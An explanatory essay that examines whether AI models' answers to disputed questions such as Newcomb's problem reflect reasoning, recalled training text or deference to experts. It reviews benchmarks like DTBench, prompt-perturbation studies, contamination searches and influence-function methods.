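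If each of the seven models had answered independently with a 21% chance of taking one box, like a decision theorist picked at random, all seven would have taken one box about once in 55,000 tries. Even with a 50% chance each, as in an evenly divided public, they would have done so only once in 128 tries. So the models either lean strongly towards one box or depend heavily on one another, or both.

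These were small tests with few runs, and the second asked for the models' "personal answers", which may have influenced them. The answers also weren't unanimous under every wording. In a later test, Claude Fable 5 took two boxes by default and one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

The early 2026 test also included the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer, and the other six models chose to smoke, against the usual evidential calculation. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this one fits functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An agent following this theory treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and picks the output that has the best results wherever the procedure runs. It takes one box because an accurate predictor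 must in effect run the procedure too, and it smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on the procedure.

However, many defenders of evidential decision theory would make the same two choices. They argue that a craving is already evidence of the lesion, so people who notice theirs learn nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Two puzzles are therefore too few to show which theory a model's answers follow.

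### DTBench and the trend among abler models

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is a much larger test. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built it, and Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which don't. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second specialist checked all the answers to the capability questions, and that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of these questions right. Its preferences therefore can't come from misunderstanding causal decision theory.

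In 2024, the DTBench team found that models with higher capability scores were more likely to give the evidential answer to attitude questions. In August 2026, they reported that this correlation was almost perfect among Anthropic's models. They used the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line. The table shows how strongly a model's tendency to reject causal decision theory correlated with three other quantities. TextArena measures general ability, and the release-date figure for Anthropic covers only its flagship models.

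| Developer | DTBench capability | TextArena score | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. DTBench capability accounts for 94% of the variation in attitude among Anthropic's models, but only about 30% among OpenAI's. For all developers together, *r* was about 0.8, and leaving out Anthropic lowered it only to 0.78, so the correlation isn't limited to Anthropic's models, though it is much stronger among them.

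It is less clear what the attitude score measures. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, DTBench's developers explained that evidential and functional decision theory nearly always agree on the benchmark's questions, so a rising score could reflect a shift towards either. Some questions also test something besides decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more in line with causal than evidential decision theory, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily say the same.

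*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, another LessWrong post, reports that when asked directly, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 runs out of 100. More capable models are therefore better described as moving away from causal decision theory than as moving towards evidential decision theory.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model. The review of the Opus 4.7 card describes a nearly linear relationship between capability and attitude on DTBench. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has no decision theory evaluation. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, reproduces the trend and adds two results.

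The first concerns effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. At higher effort, Anthropic's models scored better on the capability questions and gave more evidential answers to the attitude questions. The DTBench team looked for a similar effect on attitudes in the most recent models but found the data too noisy to conclude much, partly because extra effort hardly improves those models' capability scores.

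The second result comes from the text Mythos 5 wrote while working on the attitude questions. At the highest effort, most of these transcripts mentioned functional decision theory, and in 102 of them the model worked out what that theory or a closely related one would recommend. In 90 of the 102, it concluded that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with causal decision theory instead, and it gave the functional answer in 10. This supports the view that the evidential score reflects a preference for functional decision theory. Twelve cases are few, though, and Anthropic had no expert labels to check whether the model had applied the theory correctly.

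### Is the abler models' answer more likely to be right?

The models that best understand the two theories are the least inclined to follow causal decision theory. Since better understanding usually leads to better judgement, one could argue that causal decision theory is probably wrong and that the decision theorists who favour two boxes are probably mistaken.

The same reasoning applied to people supports two-boxing, because decision theorists, who know the arguments best, favour it much more strongly than philosophers as a whole. Anyone who accepts one-boxing because abler models favour it needs a reason to discount the decision theorists' view. One possible reason is that decision theorists pick up two-boxing from their training, but newer models could pick up one-boxing from their training too.

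Some of the trend could also arise because stronger models are better at identifying the evidential answer, even if they favour it no more than weaker ones do. Suppose a weak and a strong model both always try to choose the evidential answer, but on a question with two options the weak one identifies it 60% of the time and the strong one 98%. Their evidential scores will then be 60% and 98%. The DTBench team tested this explanation by comparing attitude questions with capability questions about the same scenario. A model's overall ability still helped to predict its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario, which counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. A few questions can measure understanding only roughly, so overall ability could still help to predict attitude by reflecting understanding that those questions miss.

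Among Anthropic's flagship models, attitude correlates exactly as strongly with release date as with capability. Each new flagship is usually more capable than the last, so anything else that changed steadily over the same period would produce a similar trend. The weaker correlation at OpenAI is some evidence against the view that understanding alone drives the trend, since understanding should have much the same effect at every company. But OpenAI's models may cover a narrower range of ability, or their scores may be noisier.

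LessWrong's members have written about Newcomb's problem for years, and few of them defend taking both boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post about the poll, asks why academic and LessWrong decision theorists disagree so much. Newer models may have been trained on more forum posts, or on more text that draws on them. Some of the June 2025 answers fit this explanation because they used the name "Omega" for the predictor, which is common on the forum but unusual among philosophers. However, the blogger was surprised that none of the June answers mentioned functional decision theory, which the forum's writers favour. A year later, Mythos 5 mentioned it in most of its transcripts at the highest effort.

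If Anthropic had steadily added more forum text to its training data, that could explain why its trend is so regular. But the company describes the training data for its June model only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and material that other models generated. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of it came from LessWrong.

Even if the forum is the source, the trend could still be evidence. More capable models were also trained on the academic case for taking two boxes. If they side with the forum because they are better at spotting bad arguments, they are like the people in Coady's example who know which weather forecaster to trust. But the survey results would be the same if they side with it only because its posts make up a larger share of their training text. In that case they are like the guru's followers, and their number adds no evidence.

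**Models trained on one another's outputs.** Developers often train a model on text that another model has written, a practice called distillation when the aim is to transfer the first model's abilities. Opinions could transfer as well. This is a real possibility, since Anthropic's training data includes material from other models, and Anthropic built safeguards into Fable 5 to detect people using it for distillation. If many companies' models had been trained on Claude's outputs, the correlation of 0.78 outside Anthropic wouldn't independently confirm the pattern. Distillation could explain how a view spread between models, but not why the first model held it.

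**Training with other agents.** Developers also train models to work in teams, sometimes with copies of the same model. Copies tend to act alike, so a model that cooperates will usually meet cooperation, and training could reward it for choosing as if its own choice were evidence of what the others will do. But agents in a team usually share a goal, and causal and evidential decision theory differ most clearly when agents' interests conflict, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic also cites an argument that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, should favour causal decision theory, because many of its methods select actions that cause high reward. The post on Kimi describes an experiment in which such training pushed a model toward causal decision theory.

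These explanations are compatible with each other and with the possibility that more capable models have noticed a real flaw in causal decision theory. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a reader thinks the trend had a 90% chance of appearing if the theory is wrong and a 60% chance if it is right, because forum text and copying could have produced it anyway. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the reader's probability that the theory is wrong from 50% to 60%, or from 30% to 39%.

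More surveys like these would do little to refine the 60% figure. Models differ in age, size, training text and post-training all at once, so a survey can't show which of these causes their answers to differ. The effort result is closer to an experiment, because when Anthropic gives one model more computation, its release date and training text stay the same. Neither can explain the change in its answers by itself, so something that happens during the extra computation must contribute.

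That could be reasoning or recall. Anthropic published part of a transcript in which Mythos 5 considers a blackmail problem. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million only if a scandal is coming or the recipient will pay, but not both. The scandal would cost $150 million. By the usual evidential calculation, the recipient should pay, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal. Mythos 5 worked out that paying can't prevent a scandal, and that someone disposed to refuse gets such letters only when a scandal is coming anyway. It concluded that the recipient should refuse, as both causal and functional decision theory recommend. It then identified the problem as coming from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, noted that they argue for refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was "No". The question had described the problem as "from the literature", which encourages a model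 to recall what the literature says.

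## Experiments that change the question or mention what experts think

An experimenter can avoid the main weakness of surveys by asking one model a question twice, with one change to the prompt. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

The right change to make depends on the explanation being tested. A recalled answer should be tied to familiar wording, so it may disappear when the question is reworded and may persist when the facts change but the question looks much the same. An inferred answer should stay the same when the question is reworded but change with the premises. If the model is deferring to someone, its answer should match the view that the prompt attributes to that source, such as a professor or "most philosophers".

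| Change to the prompt | If the model recalls | If the model infers | If the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same facts | Answer may change | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| New facts that change the right answer | Answer tends to stay | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Mention of an expert who disagrees | Answer stays | Answer changes only if the expert's view is good evidence | Answer changes |

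### Telling a model to ignore the experts

PhilBench, an informal test from 2026, includes a prompt that tells models to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about their own position. Its creator reports that this prompt changed the answers a lot, even for the most capable models. Claude Fable, for example, switched from taking two boxes to taking one in Newcomb's problem.

The simplest interpretation is that Fable's default answer was partly a report of what philosophers think, since more of them favour two boxes than one. But an instruction to ignore the consensus may also suggest that the user expects a different answer, and Newcomb's problem has only one other answer. A sycophantic model could switch for that reason. One way to check is to give the same instruction with capability questions, on which the experts are right. If the model then abandons correct answers, it is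 reacting against the consensus rather than reasoning independently.

The result also doesn't show what Fable relied on instead of deference. It may have weighed the arguments and found the case for one box stronger, or it may have fallen back on forum posts that favour one box. PhilBench's creator concluded only that the models' replies partly reflect deference, and noted that a prompt about philosophers can't test whether Claude is predicting what Anthropic wants to hear.

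### Attaching an expert's endorsement to a wrong answer

Researchers can measure deference more precisely on questions with known answers. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with an added line of the form "A [person] thinks the answer is [X]", with no reasons given. The person had one of four ranks and endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year medical student to board-certified physician.

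The models generally followed higher-ranking people more. The clearest case was an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 54.3% of questions right on MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. The table shows what happened when someone endorsed a wrong answer.

| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Questions on which the model's answer stayed the same |
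|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 | 80% |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 | 80% |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 | 76% |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 | 39% |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model was right less than 19% of the time, worse than guessing among four options. It also became more confident, with its probabilities more concentrated on one option.

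This is strong evidence of deference, but it doesn't show that the deference was unreasonable. Suppose a model assigns a 54% probability to option A and divides the rest equally among the other three. A physician who is right 90% of the time then picks B. If the physician's mistakes are equally likely to fall on any wrong option, the model should now assign B a probability of about 83%. A correct endorsement from a physician raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 38 points. The model had no information indicating that the experimenters had made half of the endorsements wrong.

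The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Four of the 11 were reasoning models, which normally write out their working before they answer. Mammen and colleagues conclude that such models are about as easy to mislead as the others, but the researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, so the reasoning models had no chance to work through the question.

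In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) included the evidence in the prompt, which made deference harder to justify. Each of their 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science or law came with an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, they showed it the question, the excerpt and its answer again, in three separate versions. One only asked it to reconsider, another told it that "another assistant" disagreed, and the third told it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. In the main experiment, the dissenting assistant gave the opposite answer without reasons.

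GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed, compared with 10.0% when someone with no stated expertise did. The specialist's disagreement lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 16.1 points across the five main models.

Accuracy fell even though every model reversed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right at first. If it then reverses right answers at a rate *h* and wrong ones at a rate *b*, it loses 90*h* correct answers and gains 10*b*, so its accuracy rises only if *b* is more than nine times *h*. In general, *b* ÷ *h* must exceed *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is the first-round accuracy, so a model that starts out more accurate has to be more selective about which answers it reverses.

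The next table shows the effect, in percentage points, of calling the dissenter a specialist. Each figure is the result with that label minus the result for the unlabelled assistant.

| Model | Extra reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

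The accuracy changes for Mistral and Claude are too small to distinguish from zero. Disagreement itself made Claude and Gemini do worse, regardless of who disagreed.

These prompts also differed slightly in their filler text, so Tang and Lin ran another version in which both dissenters gave the same two-sentence argument and only the description of the source changed. The specialist label increased reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The increases were smaller in four newer models, at 1.2 points in Grok 4.5, 2.0 in GPT-5.6-terra, and 2.4 in both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaging 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3).

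The label's effect therefore seems weaker in newer models, though the researchers tested them in a separate run. The effect also varied between models. In another test, where the dissenter gave no argument, the label made GPT-5.6-terra reverse its answer 6.8 points more often, and the specialist's disagreement lowered its accuracy by 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and was the only model selective enough to avoid losing accuracy.

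Models also responded to information about the specialist's reliability. Adding "but they may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%, while mentioning a good track record raised Grok 4.5's from 8% to 12%. A sensible novice would weigh a stranger's opinion in roughly this way, but a model that has been given the relevant excerpt has less need to.

Deference to experts normally pulls a model towards the consensus, so it is a poor explanation for a dissenting answer unless the model is wrong about what the experts think. Because of this pull, a reader who wants to know what the model can add should ask before mentioning the experts' view. Otherwise the model may repeat that view, and the reader would count the experts' opinion twice.

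### Changing the sums in Newcomb's problem

The most useful change for testing a model's reasoning is one that alters the right answer but keeps the question looking familiar. A blogger tried this in early 2026 by asking seven models whether their answers to Newcomb's problem would change if the million-dollar box held $1,001 instead.

Suppose the opaque box holds *M* dollars if the predictor forecast one box, and the predictor is right with probability *R*. The evidential values are:

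- One box: *R* × *M*
- Two boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × *M*

Taking one box has the higher value only if *R* exceeds (*M* + 1,000) ÷ (2*M*). The threshold rises as the prize shrinks.

| Prize in the opaque box | Accuracy above which one box is better | One box at 99% accuracy | Two boxes at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50.05% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| $10,000 | 55% | $9,900 | $1,100 |
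| $2,000 | 75% | $1,980 | $1,020 |
| $1,001 | 99.95% | $990.99 | $1,010.01 |

With a 99% accurate predictor, someone who follows evidential decision theory should take one box in the original problem and both boxes in the new one. Someone who follows causal decision theory should take both boxes each time.

DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy, calculated that one box is better only above about 99.95%, and went from 70% confidence in one box to 95% confidence in two. Gemini 3 kept its answer but became much less confident. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer when the blogger asked again. Grok 4 did the same calculation as DeepSeek and got about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, but still chose one box.

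The blogger considered Grok's answer more principled than DeepSeek's, though less rational in the narrow sense of maximising expected value. On this reading, if a model stops one-boxing when the prize shrinks, its original answer depended only on the payoff, not on a principle.

The opposite reading is better supported. Evidential decision theory is also a principle, and switching follows from it. DeepSeek applied one rule to two sets of numbers and got two answers, as we would expect if it was inferring them. Grok's own calculation favoured the other answer, but it kept the familiar one, which fits recall. Functional decision theory doesn't justify Grok's answer, because at 99% accuracy it gives the same values as the evidential calculation in this problem.

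Sticking with one box can still be right, because the blogger's question didn't specify the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor never errs, one-boxers get $1,001 and two-boxers get $1,000. Claude Opus 4.5 defended its answer with these figures. It may have reasoned correctly about a perfect predictor, or it may have defended an answer it already had. The first explanation doesn't apply to Grok, whose figures assumed an imperfect predictor.

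A switch to two boxes doesn't prove evidential reasoning either. Someone unsure which decision theory is right might also take one box in the original problem. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing gains $979,000 if evidential decision theory is right and loses only $1,000 if causal decision theory is right, so even a 1% chance that the evidential theory is right would be enough to justify one-boxing. In the $1,001 version, taking two boxes is better under both theories, so this person would switch too.

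The test was also small and informal. The blogger asked about the new prize in the same conversation as the original problem, which may have encouraged the models to defend their first answers. A stronger test would use separate conversations, state the accuracy, and try many combinations of prize and accuracy on both sides of the threshold. If a model switched its answer at the right point each time, it would be very unlikely to be reciting a remembered one.

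*MamaBench* (2026) applies the same kind of test to medical cases on a larger scale. It pairs cases in maternal and child health with altered versions, and measures how often a model that diagnosed the original correctly gets the altered case wrong. The rate was 50.4% for GLM-5, 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25.6% for GPT-5.4. Models would make these errors if they sometimes recognised a typical case instead of working from the patient's details, but an altered case can also be harder than the original.

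### Rewording exam questions

The reverse experiment changes a question's wording but keeps its facts. For *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects and has been on the internet for years. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question. One was a paraphrase, and the other replaced the names of key things with descriptions, much as "the playwright who wrote *Hamlet*" might replace "Shakespeare".

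| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

On average, accuracy fell by 5.1 points with paraphrases and 7.0 points with indirect descriptions. The two models that did best on the original questions lost the most, which fits the idea that familiar wording had inflated their scores.

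GPT-4o, however, improved by 8.9 points on the paraphrases. It may handle its own phrasing more easily, or its paraphrases may have made some questions clearer. Any errors introduced in paraphrasing would also have lowered the scores of models that reason well. With only 100 questions, a single score has a standard error of about five points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above guessing on the original questions, so that score is weak evidence of how the model normally answers.

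Reddy M and Karmakar also found that replacing terms with indirect descriptions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in law and ethics but only 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. They attribute the pattern to contamination, the presence of test questions in training text. But their own web search found copies of questions most often in science, technology and mathematics, which fits this explanation poorly. Exact terms also matter a lot in law, so replacing them may make a question harder or change it. The comparison between subjects is also unreliable, because the drops average 11.5 points by subject but 7.0 by model, although both should describe the same answers.

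### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed a different test, which keeps the question but replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model has to reject all the other options, because the one it associates with the question is gone.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them. The researchers then gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step.

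| Model | Original | Altered | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both, and a drop in its score suggests that it matches patterns. The scores of the two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, dropped least.

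But the altered question also requires a student to be sure that every other option is wrong before choosing "None of the other answers", and in medicine a second-best treatment is often defensible. In an ordinary exam, a student can choose the best of four options without being sure that it is right. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how much doctors' scores would have fallen.

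Models may also have learned to avoid "none of the others", which Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out is common in exams but seldom correct. In their test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU fell from 66% to 9%. A model that couldn't reason should still score about as well as guessing, so to score far below that, GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the option.

The same study tested whether memorised exam questions could explain the drops by adding a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Memorisation could explain the slightly larger drop on MMLU, but most of the loss must have some other cause, since the models were unlikely to have seen the private exam's questions.

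### Results on newer models

The best models' scores on the original MedQA questions are now too close to tell the models apart. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, report 95.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 96.0% for GPT-5, and 96.6% for Claude Fable 5 on the questions it did not refuse. Scores this high could come from excellent reasoning or from familiarity with medical exams, so altered questions are more informative.

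Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, gave models seven versions of each medical question. One had no options, and others relabelled the options, moved the right one to a fixed position, or asked for all the wrong ones. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 80% on six versions. On the version that replaced the right option with "None of the provided options", they scored 64.1% and 55.2%.

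This contrast weakens the claim that a drop shows a lack of medical reasoning. The models usually answered correctly when given no options, so they often failed to reject wrong options even when they could produce the right answer. They ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made this worse.

The same study found that models could often pick the right option without seeing the question. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B typically got 40% to 50% right this way, compared with 25% for guessing. Models can therefore use clues in the options, such as their style, to answer correctly without medical reasoning or an expert's opinion.

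Kim and Jung (2026) dealt with several of these problems in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They used mathematics questions, where wrong options are clearly wrong. They removed the right option, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and set a penalty for choosing a wrong one. They then looked at the questions each model had answered correctly every time in their original form, so not knowing the answer couldn't explain a failure. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of these questions, Gemini 3.0 Flash on 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

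Gemini 3.0 Flash's failure rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2% when the prompt mentioned the penalty but didn't warn that every option might be wrong. Its mathematical ability was the same in both cases, so much of the failure came from answering as if an exam question must have a right answer among its options. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect. GPT-5-mini's failure rate was 42.2% on a test of mixed subjects, compared with 12.8% in mathematics, although the tests also differed in other ways.

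A model might correctly answer "none of the above" only because it is confused. *DialToM* (2026), a test of predicting how conversations will continue, checked for this by including questions that did have a right option. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor GPT-5 was choosing "none" just because it was unsure. When no option was right, Gemini chose "none" 93% to 99% of the time and GPT-5 chose it 62% to 87% of the time. When one was right, Gemini chose "none" at most 4% of the time and GPT-5 at most 2%.

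A model can choose the right answer without explaining it correctly. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions that left out information needed for an answer, so the right choice was "none of the above". On the English questions, several models, including GPT-OSS-120B, made that choice more than 85% of the time, but their explanations supported it between 8% and 30% of the time.

### When an answer doesn't change

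Giving the same answer through every rewording doesn't show that a model is reasoning, because a well-learned opinion would also stay the same. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from memorisation, which it defines as near-exact reproduction of text, and from comprehension, which can also give correct answers without reasoning. Rewording Newcomb's problem, for example by calling the boxes envelopes, interferes with near-exact reproduction but has much less effect on a model that recognises the problem in any wording and knows what people usually say about it.

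Likelihood ratios measure how much each kind of test can add. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reasoned answer stays the same when the question is reworded 95% of the time, and a well-learned opinion does so 85% of the time. An unchanged answer then favours reasoning by a ratio of only 1.1. If a reasoned answer changes correctly with the premises 80% of the time and a well-learned opinion does so 20% of the time, a correct change favours reasoning by a ratio of 4. Changing the premises is therefore usually more informative than any number of paraphrases, as long as the altered question is new to the model. The $1,001 version is now online with its solution, so later models may recall that too.

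On questions that divide experts, changing the premises tests something narrower than it does on exam questions. It can show that a model's answer follows from a theory, but not that the theory is right. DeepSeek's answers to both versions, including its switch to two boxes in the second, fit evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would say that its first answer was wrong and that it reached the right answer the second time for the wrong reason.

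## Tracing an answer to training text and to the model's working

Changing a prompt can show which details an answer depends on, but not where the model got the answer. Researchers look for the source by searching the training text, estimating what particular documents contributed, and examining how the model gets from question to answer.

### Why training text is a poor sample of expert opinion

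A model that only repeated its training text would still agree with experts if that text reflected what experts think. But *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that much expert judgement never gets into print. Harry Collins, a sociologist, spent 45 years among the physicists who study gravitational waves. In a 2014 study, he sent a small group of them a paper by a physics professor that questioned whether the standard kind of detector could pick up the waves. One recipient called it professionally done, with clear figures and well-explained equations. The physicists still chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity.

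These reasons are easy to write down when someone asks for them, but Collins and Thorne are more interested in the judgement behind them, such as a sense of which journals matter. They argue that physicists acquire this judgement mainly by talking to colleagues, in conversations that language models can't learn from. People who think a paper isn't worth reading also rarely publish a reply, so a model's training text may contain the fringe paper and later papers by its supporters, but nothing against it.

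Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn similar criteria from written sources. The gap should shrink once experts have written about a question at length. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, every model said no, which agrees with a large published literature. The problem is worst for new research and for ideas that experts dismiss without comment.

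They also make the stronger claim that models only seem to get cleverer because people keep publishing solutions for them to absorb, or because developers add corrections by hand. That can't be the whole explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how, in May 2026, a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which had no published solution to absorb. The point about unwritten judgement doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

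Vocabulary sometimes shows which writers a model has drawn on. The name "Omega" for the predictor in Newcomb's problem points to the forum LessWrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer shaped by forum posts uses the name 40% of the time, and one shaped by academic papers uses it 2% of the time. Seeing "Omega" then multiplies the odds that the answer was shaped by the forum rather than the papers by 20, while not seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the papers by only about 1.6. But the name is evidence about where the model learned to describe the problem, and the model could still have worked out its choice. Similarly, someone who first read about the problem on the forum might say "Omega" while disagreeing with everyone there.

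### Searching for matching passages

Most companies keep their training text private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text behind its Olmo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an Olmo model's answer with all of it, about 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find every run of words in the answer that also appears word for word in the training text, keeping only the longest version of each.
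2. Keep the runs made up of the rarest combinations of words. For an answer of 400 tokens, this leaves 20 runs.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The search takes about four and a half seconds on average. It is this fast because the tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. The tool can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

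In one example, an Olmo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found a line of its calculation word for word in the post-training data. The line works out how many ways there are to choose four things from ten. The model may have copied it, but anyone doing that calculation might write it the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer.

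Finding no match is also weak evidence, because an exact search misses text whose wording has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did better than another method on passages of seven tokens but much worse on passages longer than 15. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain appear in many unrelated documents. Some newer tools can find matches despite such changes. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test questions that a more flexible search flagged as contaminated and an exact search missed.

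Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training text by meaning. They used one model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content got similar lists. A second model then judged whether the closest matches posed the same problem. They searched all the post-training data for Olmo 3 that they could convert this way, and 1% of its pretraining text. Every exercise in one set of coding tests had an equivalent in this data, as did 76% of problems in a harder set. The filters that developers use to remove test questions caught at most 6.5% of these equivalents.

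Searching by meaning suits opinions better than searching for exact phrases, since "leave the thousand dollars behind" and "one-boxers end up rich" support the same choice in different words. But for Newcomb's problem it could return many passages on both sides without showing which affected the model's answer.

### Estimating what a document contributed

The most direct way to learn whether a document affected an answer is to remove the document from the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing this for billions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining.

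The method relies on the loss, a number that is higher when a piece of text surprises the model more. For a document and for an answer, researchers calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would raise or lower it. If the two gradients point in similar directions, weight changes that make the document less surprising also make the answer less surprising, so the document probably supported the answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

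influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

Here L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. The formula includes H because removing a document shifts the weights furthest in directions that hardly affect the loss on the rest of the training text. A positive score means removing the document should make the answer less likely.

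The result is an approximation even in simple cases. Suppose a "model" consists of one number, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. Removing the 10 would lower the average to 2. The influence method treats the removal as a small adjustment and predicts a fall of (10 − 4) ÷ 4 = 1.5, to 2.5. For a language model, H is also too large to calculate exactly, so it has to be approximated too.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare recall with reasoning. The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The models, from the company Cohere, had 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The researchers then checked whether each answer appeared in its 500 most influential documents.

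| Type of question | Answer found, smaller model | Answer found, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

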